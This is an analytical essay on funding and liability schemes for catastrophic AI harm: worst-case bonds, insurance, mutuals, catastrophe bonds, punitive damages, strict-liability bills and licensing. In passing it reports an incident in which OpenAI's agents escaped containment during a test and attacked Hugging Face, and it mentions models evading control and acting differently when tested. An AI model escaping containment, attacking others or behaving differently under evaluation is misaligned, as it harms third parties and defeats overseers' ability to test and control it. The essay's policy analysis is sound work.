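A short search of web pages and preprints found no proposal for a refundable worst-case bond on AI developers, though one may exist in a forum post or under another name. The closest schemes are deposits for AI agents, AI systems that take actions such as making payments or editing a database. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes that an agent's provider keep a reserve in escrow. If a check confirmed that the agent misbehaved, a smart contract (a program that moves money automatically under agreed conditions) would pay out from the reserve.

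*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (2026) describes a similar deposit for losses with a known upper limit. In tests on a database system, the deposit substantially reduced uncompensated harm. In *Resourced Authority* (2026), a company that runs an agent posts a bond and loses money from it if the agent is verified to have caused harm. The company never owes more than the bond as long as the agent stays within its authorised limits.

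These deposits suit accidents such as a deleted database, because the owner can calculate the cost of restoring it. They would cover little of the harm from a frontier model that helped someone build a biological weapon. If the law also limited the company's liability to its bond, the victims would bear the remaining losses.

### Could the developers pay?

The case for making developers put up money in advance depends partly on whether they would be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages a court awarded. Trout (2025) examined their finances in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* He works for an AI insurance company but says it did not fund the research.

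Trout asked whether each developer could survive an unexpected $20 billion liability. He chose this amount because it is about the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company, and he did not try to estimate how much harm AI could do.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft would easily pass this test, since each had assets and yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The startups were much weaker. Trout's figures for five of them date from 2024 and the first half of 2025:

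| Company | Yearly revenue | Valuation | Could it pay $20 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $3.7 billion | $300 billion | Unclear |
| xAI | $100 million | $80 billion | More likely than the other startups |
| Anthropic | About $2 billion | About $60 billion | Possibly, by raising more money |
| Scale AI | About $900 million | About $13 billion | Probably not |
| Mistral | About $30 million | About $6 billion | Probably not |

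A developer with a high valuation might still be unable to pay victims. OpenAI lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024, and its main assets were probably its software and its staff, who could leave. Trout thinks its investors might cover a $20 billion liability, but they might instead rush to sell their shares and push the company into bankruptcy.

He considers xAI safer, partly because Elon Musk, then worth about $374 billion, backs it. But shareholders aren't normally liable for a company's debts, so Musk's fortune would help victims only if he chose to rescue the company.

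OpenAI and Anthropic have grown several times larger since then, so a $20 billion liability would now be less likely to bankrupt either of them. But $20 billion may be far below the worst case. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) consider a catastrophe with $100 billion in direct damage. They say it could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown. Very few companies could pay for even the direct damage.

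Trout concluded that inability to pay was not the industry's main problem, which surprised him because he had argued the opposite in earlier work. He thinks the race for market share and founders' overconfidence do more to discourage safety. Companies also underinvest in safety research because their competitors share the benefits. He guesses that Musk and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, would not act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. If he is right, that weakens the case for any scheme that relies on money to make developers careful.

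### Who would put up the money

Proposals for dealing with catastrophic harm from AI differ in who pays, when they pay, and who bears the loss after a disaster.

| Proposal | Who puts up money | When | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | Every year | Insurers, up to the policy's limit |
| Government indemnity | Developers, through fees | Every year | The government |
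| Industry mutual, an insurer that developers own | Developers, through premiums | Every year | All the members |
| Shared residual liability | Nobody in advance | After a disaster that one developer can't pay for | The other developers |
| AI catastrophe bonds and AI risk bonds | Investors, in return for yearly payments from developers | Before a disaster | Investors |
| Punitive damages for near misses | The developer | After a smaller accident | The developer |
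| Strict liability alone | Nobody in advance | After a disaster | The developer until its money runs out, then the victims |
| Certification with protection from liability | Nobody in advance | Never, for the protected harms | Victims who can't collect from the person who misused the model |

None of these proposals returns a deposit to a developer that turns out to be harmless. A mutual insurer comes closest, because it can return surplus premiums to its members.

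### Insurance on the nuclear model

Several of these ideas draw on how the nuclear industry is insured. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of an American reactor has to buy private insurance, now about $500 million for each site. All the country's operators share the cost of a second layer, which brings the total to about $16 billion, but they pay for it only after an accident that costs more than the first layer covers.

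In 2024 Trout proposed a similar arrangement for AI. For a narrow set of catastrophes, a developer's liability would be strict (victims would not have to prove carelessness), exclusive (they could sue only the developer, not the businesses that used its model) and limited (the developer would owe nothing above a cap). Making one company responsible lets insurers concentrate their money on covering it. Victims or the government would bear any harm above the cap.

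In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) proposes that the government cover disasters too large for private insurers. Every developer would have to join the program and pay a fee based on how risky its work was. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including people at the AI companies.

Experts at those companies have a reason to call the risk low. Trout therefore suggests a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will say. The method rewards experts for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Under certain assumptions, this makes honesty the best strategy, but it doesn't correct experts' honest mistakes.

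The fees would help pay for safety research through "quadratic financing", which favours projects that many developers support. If developers contribute *c₁*, *c₂* and so on to a project, it receives

*(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²*

If four developers each gave $1 million, the government would add $12 million to fund a $16 million project, but it would add nothing if one developer gave $4 million alone. For a disaster that left nobody to compensate, the scheme would work as a tax on risk, because developers wouldn't get their fees back.

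### When insurance makes a company safer

Shavell found that insurance can make a company less careful. According to Trout (2025), insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. He thinks this is most likely when a specialised insurer covers a few large companies against catastrophes. His best example is American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and bases its premiums partly on the results.

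The liability rule also affects the insurer's incentives. Under negligence, courts tend to compare a company's conduct with the usual practice in its industry, so a single insurer that covers the whole industry can save money by keeping that standard low. Under strict liability, the insurer has more to gain from preventing accidents.

Trout compares two ways in which a legislature could make AI companies buy insurance:

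| | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy it | Many AI developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| What it covers | Mostly small, frequent accidents | Specific catastrophes, which insurers may not exclude |
| Amount | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may sell it | Any insurer, including a developer's own subsidiary | Only insurers with strong credit ratings, and no such subsidiaries |

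He expects the weaker version to achieve very little. Insurers would probably offer small policies and wait to see how many claims came in, while the largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. A subsidiary's policy has much the same weakness as a coal company's self-bond.

Insurers might be unwilling to sell the stronger version. They told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the limit, but he expects the market to fail for policies much above $500 million. At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. The biggest developers could afford this, but the policy would cover only a tenth of the $20 billion in Trout's test.

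He proposes that governments encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers cover the risk jointly if the developers don't. Governments have had to intervene before, in the early days of nuclear power and after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when terrorism insurance became scarce.

Insurers may also be unable to tell a safe AI developer from a dangerous one. Trout attributes this objection to Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied the record of cyber insurance. He replies that an insurer can still charge more for larger operations and refuse to cover companies that lack certain safeguards. Charging by size may discourage a developer from releasing models too widely, but it gives the developer no reason to make each model safer.

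Trout's historical cases suggest that insurers do fairly well with dangers they have thought about, even rare ones. They have priced nuclear accidents reasonably well, but terrorism in 2001 and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic surprised them. With AI, insurers can only investigate dangers that someone has thought of, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, which experts have already raised as a possibility.

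### Making competitors share the loss

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* has more than 30 contributors from insurers, universities and AI companies, not all of whom endorse everything in it. Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer policies worth billions of dollars for AI agents by 2030 if they shared data and agreed on standards. But they expect biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI to require special institutions, possibly including a mutual insurer for frontier developers.

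Members of a mutual pay premiums to an insurer that they own together. A mutual of AI developers would resemble the associations that Costanza and Cornwell suggested for small companies, but with far fewer members. It would need to inspect its members and charge the riskier ones more, but competitors may not want to show one another how their models work.

The members' accidents may not be independent, either. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models for more than 80 per cent of deployments. A flaw in one company's model could therefore cause losses at thousands of businesses at once.

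Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that frontier AI developers share any liability that one of them cannot pay, with no money collected beforehand. If a developer caused $100 billion of harm and could pay only $40 billion, the others would owe the remaining $60 billion. He modelled this on the associations that American states use to pay claims when an insurer fails. On Oxford Law Blogs (2025), he argues that the plan would also address the race between companies, because each developer would have a reason to worry about its competitors' safety.

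The plan avoids the cost of holding a large deposit. But a careful developer could go bankrupt because of a reckless one it could not stop. A major AI disaster might also scare investors away from the industry, leaving the other developers short of money just when they had to pay.

### Bonds that developers sell to investors

Two proposals use the word "bond" for an arrangement in which investors put up the money and lose it if a defined disaster happens. This is very different from an assurance bond.

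*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) proposes AI catastrophe bonds modelled on those that insurers use for hurricanes. A separate legal entity would hold investors' money, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly return. If a disaster met the bond's conditions, the money would go towards compensation. Otherwise, the investors would get it back. Regulators could require developers to have such bonds before granting them a licence.

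Reti and Weil assume an expected loss of 2 per cent of the money each year. Investors in a new and poorly understood risk would want several times that amount on top, so the yearly payment would be

*2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%*

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the cover could grow to $3 billion to $5 billion within years. The 2 per cent figure is their own estimate, because there is no record of AI catastrophes to calculate it from.

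The developer makes yearly payments whether or not there is a disaster, and the investors lose the principal if there is one. As with a surety bond, the developer has a reason to be careful only if safer developers pay less. Reti and Weil would base part of the payment on an independent index of each developer's safety practices. On $100 million of cover, paying 10 per cent instead of 14 per cent saves $4 million a year. This is small for companies that, by their account, already spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on safety research and compliance.

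Choosing what should trigger payment is also difficult. Relying on a court judgment would be accurate but slow. Relying on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining unauthorised control of a certain amount of computing power, would be faster but might not reflect the actual harm. Reti and Weil also consider paying when losses across the industry pass a threshold, which avoids arguments over who was responsible but weakens each developer's reason to be careful. Investors face another problem, because an AI disaster would probably also reduce the value of any technology shares they owned.

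AI risk bonds are a similar proposal for unpredictable behaviour by current AI systems. Each developer would write its own definition of the event that triggers payment, and independent auditors would assess the definition and the developer's safety practices. Investors would then demand a higher return for a riskier system. Suppose they could earn 3 per cent safely and cared only about their average return. If the chance of losing everything in a year was *p*, they would need a return of

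*1.03 / (1 − p) − 1*

This is about 5.1 per cent when *p* is 2 per cent and about 8.4 per cent when *p* is 5 per cent, so a developer that made its system safer would pay less.

The formula implies that investors in an AI risk bond should accept a lower return if the developer defines the event narrowly, because they are less likely to lose their money. Supporters of these bonds instead expect investors to punish a developer for defining the event too narrowly. A narrow definition hurts victims whose losses fall outside it, and they have no part in setting the price. A regulator would probably have to write the definition or at least set a minimum scope.

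### Charging for near misses

A developer that causes a catastrophe may have too little money to pay for it, but it can usually pay for a smaller accident. In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, who later wrote the catastrophe-bond proposal with Reti, suggested that courts charge developers for the larger risks they take when smaller accidents happen. Courts would add punitive damages if an accident showed that the developer had risked a disaster it couldn't pay for, even if it had not acted maliciously or recklessly.

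A possible case is the July 2026 incident in which, as *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* recounts, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Suppose a similar incident did $10 million of damage, and the court thought it had a one-in-1,000 chance of becoming a $100 billion catastrophe. If the developer could pay only $20 billion of that, the punitive damages would be

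*0.001 × ($100 billion − $20 billion) = $80 million*

The developer would pay $90 million in total and would not have to keep any money on deposit. But if the chance were one in 10,000, the punitive damages would be only $8 million. The court would need to know this probability, and nobody does. A developer that had no smaller accidents before its first catastrophe would also never pay the punitive damages.

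Large punitive awards might also be unconstitutional in the United States. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable. The $80 million award is eight times the compensation, but if the chance of catastrophe were one in 100, the formula would give $800 million, or eighty times.

### A strict-liability bill with no deposit

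The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a model bill in July 2026 for American states to adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes their models cause. It defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or illnesses, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The bill would apply to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations in a training run.

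The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a short summary of the bill, argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. The Institute for Law & AI also supported strict liability for AI developers, on economic grounds, in a commentary on an earlier California bill.

The model bill does not require insurance, a bond or a deposit. Victims would no longer need to prove fault, but they would still need to show that the AI model caused the harm, and the developer might be unable to pay. The bill reduces this second risk by letting victims collect the full amount from any frontier developer that contributed to the model. For example, if a frontier startup modified a model that Meta had released, people harmed by the modified model might be able to collect from Meta. For a model that anyone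 can download, this liability would last for five years after release.

One clause could make it harder for developers to get insurance, because it voids any contract that requires someone other than a frontier developer to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the Act. The Institute wants to stop developers from shifting their liability to customers, but a liability insurance policy is also a contract to indemnify. A court might read the clause more narrowly, but a state that wants developers to buy insurance should add an exception for it.

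### Certification in exchange for protection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes reducing some of the liability that the model bill increases. Private organisations, authorised and overseen by the government, would certify frontier developers that chose to take part. In exchange, the developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Several of these organisations would compete, and a developer would need to meet the standards of only one, according to *Liability for misuse of models*, a summary on the forum LessWrong.

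There is a reasonable case for this. A general-purpose model may have millions of users, and its developer can't foresee everything they will do with it. If a developer could owe billions for a customer's crime, it might withhold a useful model or restrict it so heavily that honest customers suffer. Certification also lets the government ask for precautions before a disaster without having to estimate how much the disaster would cost.

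But if a customer used a certified model to cause $1 billion of damage, the victims could sue only the customer, who would probably have little money. The developer would no longer have a financial reason to take precautions beyond the standard, unless it worried about its reputation or losing its certificate. Competition among certifiers could also weaken the standards, since developers could choose the easiest one. Insurers sometimes compete by charging too little, but they lose their own money when a customer has an accident. A certifier would need a comparable penalty for approving a dangerous developer.

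Ball's proposal would protect certified developers from liability for misuse by customers, so a developer would presumably still be liable if its own agents escaped during a test and attacked another company.

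## Testing a worst-case bond on frontier AI

Suppose a legislature wanted to require a worst-case bond from a company that trains frontier AI models. The company has $60 billion in yearly revenue, roughly breaks even and holds $150 billion in cash. It plans to train a new model, use it internally for several months and then sell access to it. This example illustrates how such a bond might work and is not a published proposal. The legislature would first have to decide when the company must post the money.

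### Training, internal use or release

A bond that started at release would be the easiest to administer, because the company has to announce its product anyway. But it would not have covered the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a test. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that the dangers of AI begin during development, since a model could escape its developer's control or a thief could use it to work on biological weapons. The paper also cites research suggesting that companies may use their most advanced models internally for long periods, where regulators can't see them.

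California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, already covers these earlier stages. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

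- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill that passed in 2025 set the harm threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, but the final version follows California's law closely, and neither law requires a bond.

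Copying California's definition into a bond law would leave gaps. An economic slump after a cyberattack would not count as property damage, and ten thousand separate frauds would not count as one incident. The word "foreseeable" is also awkward for a worst-case bond, which is meant to cover poorly understood harms.

Both states' laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. This threshold would be a workable trigger for a bond, because a company knows before it starts a training run whether the run will exceed it, but it is a crude measure of danger. Kierans and colleagues explain that the European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth as many, has capabilities dangerous enough to pose a "systemic risk", and that it can also designate other models.

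Before training, nobody can say much about what a new model will be able to do, so a worst-case estimate would be little more than a guess. The regulator could ask for a modest bond before training, a larger one before the model acts on its own inside the company, and a still larger one before release. One bond, sized for the model that could do the most harm, could cover all the company's models, much as the Dutch method for chemical sites counts only the largest store. That bond would be too small if several models shared a flaw and failed together.

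### One billion, a hundred billion or a trillion

A $1 billion bond would fully cover only the smallest property losses that California calls catastrophic. A $100 billion bond would cover the direct damage in the scenario that Trout and colleagues consider, but not the several trillion dollars of lost output that might follow. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses "catastrophic" for harms such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. At $10 million per life, a little less than American agencies typically use, 100,000 deaths would be a $1 trillion loss.

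These figures come from scenarios and definitions, and none of them is an upper limit. If the losses are heavy-tailed, a regulator who considered rarer disasters would need a much larger bond.

The table compares three bonds with the finances of OpenAI and Anthropic, assuming that a deposit earns five percentage points less than the company could earn elsewhere.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
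| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 (unaudited) | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 (unaudited) | $10.9 billion | $567 million |
| Valuation, November 2026 | $1.25 trillion | $1.3 trillion to $1.75 trillion |
| Yearly cost of a $1 billion bond ($50 million) | 0.1% of revenue | 0.07% of revenue |
| Yearly cost of a $100 billion bond ($5 billion) | 12.5% of revenue | 7.4% of revenue |
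| Yearly cost of a $1 trillion bond ($50 billion) | 125% of revenue | 74% of revenue |

The percentages are based on third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. They would be lower if the revenue figures reflected the companies' latest growth. For example, Goel reports in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* that Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year by the end of October.

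Goel took Anthropic's revenue from the company's IPO filing. The OpenAI figures come from Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, which relied on documents the company showed investors. OpenAI's valuation is the price in a private funding round, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly Raises $15B At $1.25 Trillion Valuation*. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives about $1.3 trillion for existing shares.

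A company with a high valuation may still be unable to raise the deposit. The commentator thezvi calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing. Its share sale and a private placement raised over $107 billion more, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic could find $100 billion, but it has also promised to buy nearly $900 billion of computing. To raise $1 trillion, it would need about twelve more share sales the size of this one, which was the largest in history.

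OpenAI has less room to post such a bond. Its November funding round raised $15 billion, half of what it first sought, though *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) gives the figure as $11 billion. Either sum would cover less than five months of losses at OpenAI's third-quarter rate.

Insurers or sureties couldn't cover the shortfall. Trout puts the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, so a single $1 trillion bond would use up nearly all of it. Anthropic warned in its filing that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*.

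The hypothetical company could post a $100 billion bond from its cash, but it could also pay that amount after losing a lawsuit, so the bond would put little more of its money at stake. A $1 trillion bond would add more to liability, which alone would leave most of the harm from a $1 trillion disaster unpaid, but the company couldn't afford to post it.

A ring-fenced $100 billion deposit would still protect victims, because the company couldn't spend it before a disaster and the suppliers of its computing power couldn't claim it in a bankruptcy.

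The carrying cost could also change how executives behave. Trout cites the scholar John Downer, who observes that managers have little reason to prevent very rare accidents because they hold their jobs for only a few years and answer for quarterly earnings. A $5 billion yearly cost would appear in those earnings immediately.

Trout doubted that having to hold more cash would change executives' behaviour, but he was considering a fixed requirement. Executives would probably care more about the money if they could get half of it back by providing evidence of safety.

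### Harm that no payment can repair

Anthropic says in its IPO filing that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Such risks are a problem for Perrings's test of surprise. Some experts would not be astonished if AI caused human extinction, so the test doesn't clearly exclude that outcome. Trout cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who put the chance of it happening within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent.

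A regulator who agreed with Hinton would have to base the bond on the cost of human extinction. Eight billion lives at $10 million each come to $80 quadrillion, roughly 700 times annual world output. No company could post even a thousandth of that, so the bond would amount to a ban. Legislators who want a ban should debate and pass one openly.

Human extinction would also leave no victims to compensate and nobody to collect the deposit. The threat of losing the deposit would not further deter executives, because they would die in the same event.

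A bond could still provide some deterrence against a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because the company pays the carrying cost beforehand. A large bond makes dangerous work less profitable and rewards the company for showing that the danger is smaller.

It might also help indirectly. Trout expects preventing smaller catastrophes to make extinction less likely, to the extent that the two risks are correlated. For example, better containment might prevent both a damaging cyberattack and a permanent loss of control. But a company could have an excellent record and still leave a dangerous flaw in place if that flaw never caused a small accident.

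### What evidence would justify a refund

The company would probably use a safety case to ask for its money back. In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step why its system is safe enough for a particular use, and backs each step with evidence. The nuclear power and aviation industries already use them. Buhl and colleagues explain that the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the developer makes a convincing argument. Costanza and Cornwell's bond also puts the burden of proof on the company that posts it.

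Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The developer has to show that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. The developer argues that the model couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried, and supports this with its own tests, experts' opinions and a report from outside testers. The argument includes an allowance for further training and for a year of improvements in how people use the model. Once the model exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new safety case.

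No accident record could prove such a low probability. If a model has caused no disaster in *n* years, and the yearly chance stays the same, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident only that this chance is below about

*3/n*

The developer would need 30 million years without a disaster to show that the annual risk is as low as one in ten million. Running many copies of the model wouldn't help much, because they could all have the same flaw. The refund would therefore have to depend on reasoning about what the model can do.

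This reasoning is simplest for weak models. Once a model can help someone build a weapon, the developer has to argue that its safeguards will hold, or that the model won't use its abilities to cause a catastrophe. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to show this reliably for future systems with more dangerous capabilities. A regulator following their advice would therefore return money most readily for weak models, which need a bond least.

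Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on the moment of release. They want safety cases to cover a model from the start of development until its retirement, just as an aircraft's safety depends on careful engineering decisions throughout its development and not merely on passing its tests. They also warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. A bond would increase the temptation to do this, because a convincing document could save the company billions of dollars a year.

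The company would also control most of the evidence. It knows which tests it ran, what went into the training data and how earlier versions of the model behaved. It could run twenty evaluations and submit the best five. Kierans and colleagues point out that safety claims are mostly checked by the companies themselves or by evaluators they hire to test the finished product.

The regulator could choose the evaluators, pay them from the interest on the deposit and give them access during training. It could also keep part of the bond if the company hid a bad result. According to thezvi, Anthropic will accept evaluators embedded in the company, so such access seems practical. But even good evaluators can miss dangers they don't think to test for, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently when it isn't being tested.

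A cautious regulator might return $20 billion of a $100 billion bond after the outside evaluation, and another $30 billion after two years of monitored use. It could keep the remaining $50 billion to cover delayed harm until a few years after the company retired the model.

### Weights that nobody can recall

A company can retire a model by switching it off if the model runs only on the company's own servers. Once the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a computer needs to run it, other people can copy them, remove the safeguards with further training and keep using the model for decades. Theft could have the same effect, so a company that keeps its weights secret would have to show that they were still secure before it got its money back.

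For a published model, the regulator could never be sure that the danger had passed. A five-year bond would pay nothing if someone misused the weights in year six, but holding a $100 billion bond for twenty years would cost as much as the deposit.

The danger might fall as defences improve, for example if software companies fix the weaknesses that the model could exploit. It might also fall because other freely available models become just as capable, so this one no longer gives criminals much extra help. A refund for the second reason would be strange, because the company would get its money back as a result of its competitors publishing something equally dangerous.

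Delaying publication would be more useful. The company could sell access through its own servers for a year, under a bond, and publish the weights only if evaluators found little danger. If they found that the model could help someone kill thousands of people, refusing permission to publish would protect the public better than taking a deposit.

### Who would claim for the Hugging Face intrusion

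The July 2026 intrusion is a useful test of how a regulator would draw on the bond. Hugging Face would have been the main claimant, for lost business and the cost of investigating the intrusion and securing its systems. Companies that keep their models on its platform might also have claimed for the cost of checking their files. Suppose Hugging Face lost $7 million and its customers lost $3 million, amounts invented for illustration.

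A quasi-judicial body like the one Costanza and Cornwell proposed could decide the claims. It would probably find causation easier to establish than in a case of lung disease, because investigators could compare the two companies' computer records. But much of the evidence would be in OpenAI's logs, so the law would have to require developers to preserve their logs and hand them over. The body would also have to decide whether to pay customers who checked their files and found nothing wrong. It should probably pay for reasonable checks, since the intrusion made them necessary.

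If the body accepted every claim, it would award $10 million, which is 1 per cent of a $1 billion bond and 0.01 per cent of a $100 billion bond. A company of OpenAI's size could pay this without a bond, so it would make sense to bill it first and draw on the deposit only if the company didn't pay. If the bond covered only harm that met California's definition, the victims would get nothing from it.

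The intrusion would matter more as evidence about the worst case. If it persuaded the regulator to raise a bond from $20 billion to $30 billion, the company would pay another $500 million a year in carrying costs, fifty times the damage. This would give the company a strong reason both to contain its agents better and to hide the next incident. The law could discourage concealment by raising the bond much more for a hidden incident than for one the company reported promptly.

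Misuse by an outsider would lead to harder disputes. Kierans and colleagues note that nuclear operators remain liable for harm that third parties cause if the operator's security was inadequate. Under a similar rule, people harmed by a terrorist with a stolen model could claim on the bond if the developer had guarded the model badly, but might get nothing if the developer had taken every reasonable precaution. Strict liability would let them claim in both cases, but the developer would then pay for a crime it couldn't reasonably have prevented.

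### Competition, relocation and open weights

A $100 billion bond would favour the richest companies. Smaller developers would need wealthy partners, possibly the companies that already dominate the industry. The Korea Times lists Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the investors in Anthropic's $26 billion private placement.

Supporters of the bond could reply that it would apply only to the largest training runs, which most startups can't afford anyway, and that companies with less dangerous models would post less. This is a good answer for a $1 billion bond, but a $100 billion bond would also exclude companies that can afford to train a frontier model. If only two or three companies remained, a flaw in any one company's models would do more damage.

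A company might also move abroad to avoid the bond. To discourage this, the legislature could require the bond from anyone who sells a frontier model in its territory, wherever the model is trained. A company could then avoid the bond only by giving up its customers there.

Whether the company stayed would depend on its profits in the country. Suppose the hypothetical company earned half its revenue there, $30 billion, and $3 billion of that was profit. A carrying cost of $5 billion a year would drive it out, but a cost of $1 billion wouldn't. The rule also wouldn't apply to a company that trained and used a dangerous model entirely abroad, even if the harm crossed the border. Only an agreement between governments could cover that case.

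Developers of open-weight models may earn nothing from people who download their models, and they can't control what those people do with them. A large bond could stop these developers from publishing models that researchers want to study and that small businesses want to use without depending on a big AI company.

One answer is to base the bond on the danger a model adds to what is already available, which would be very little for most open models. A government or charity could also pay the carrying cost of the bond for a model with large public benefits. Neither answer helps with a model that is both very useful and very dangerous. Treating open-weight developers more strictly is reasonable in that case, because they can't correct a mistake after publishing the weights.

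Executives and officials might also treat the bond as permission to take the risk. A company that had deposited $100 billion could claim that it had covered the worst case. Kierans and colleagues similarly point out that a legal cap on liability for a nuclear accident does not limit how much harm the accident can do. The law could state that posting a bond doesn't authorise the activity or limit the company's liability. This would settle the legal question, but an agency with few inspectors might still rely too much on the deposit.

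### A smaller bond with a licence

A smaller bond that grew in steps would avoid some of these problems. The legislature could combine it with a licence, which would determine whether the company may go ahead at all, and with liability for any harm above the bond. For example:

| Stage | What the licence requires | Total bond | Carrying cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Secure storage of the weights | $1 billion | $50 million |
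| Internal use in which the model can act on its own | Tested containment and outside monitoring | $5 billion | $250 million |
| Sale to the public | Independent review of the safety case | $20 billion | $1 billion |

The $20 billion is Trout's rough limit for commercial insurance, so this would no longer be a worst-case bond.

After a $100 billion disaster, the full worst-case bond would cover all the damage. Under the stepped version, victims would get up to $20 billion from the bond and have to sue for the other $80 billion. The hypothetical company would start with $130 billion in cash outside the bond, so victims would have a good chance of collecting if it hadn't spent the money or lost it to other creditors. After a $1 trillion disaster, victims could get at most the company's $150 billion in cash under either version.

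The stepped bond would save the company $4 billion a year compared with the $100 billion bond, but it would give the company less reason to do research, because evidence that halved the bond would save it $500 million a year instead of $2.5 billion. Even so, $500 million a year could pay for a lot of testing.

Licensing requires officials to judge whether a model is safe enough, and the main objection is that they may know too little or give in to industry pressure. Kysar liked bonds partly because they require less foresight from regulators. But his argument holds only if money can cover the worst plausible harm. If a model might permanently escape human control, someone has to decide whether to allow the work, however much the company has deposited.

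A licensing agency could refuse permission until the company had better evidence. The company would lose sales in the meantime, which would give it a reason to pay for research, much as Perrings hoped his bond would. The agency would not need to put a price on human extinction.
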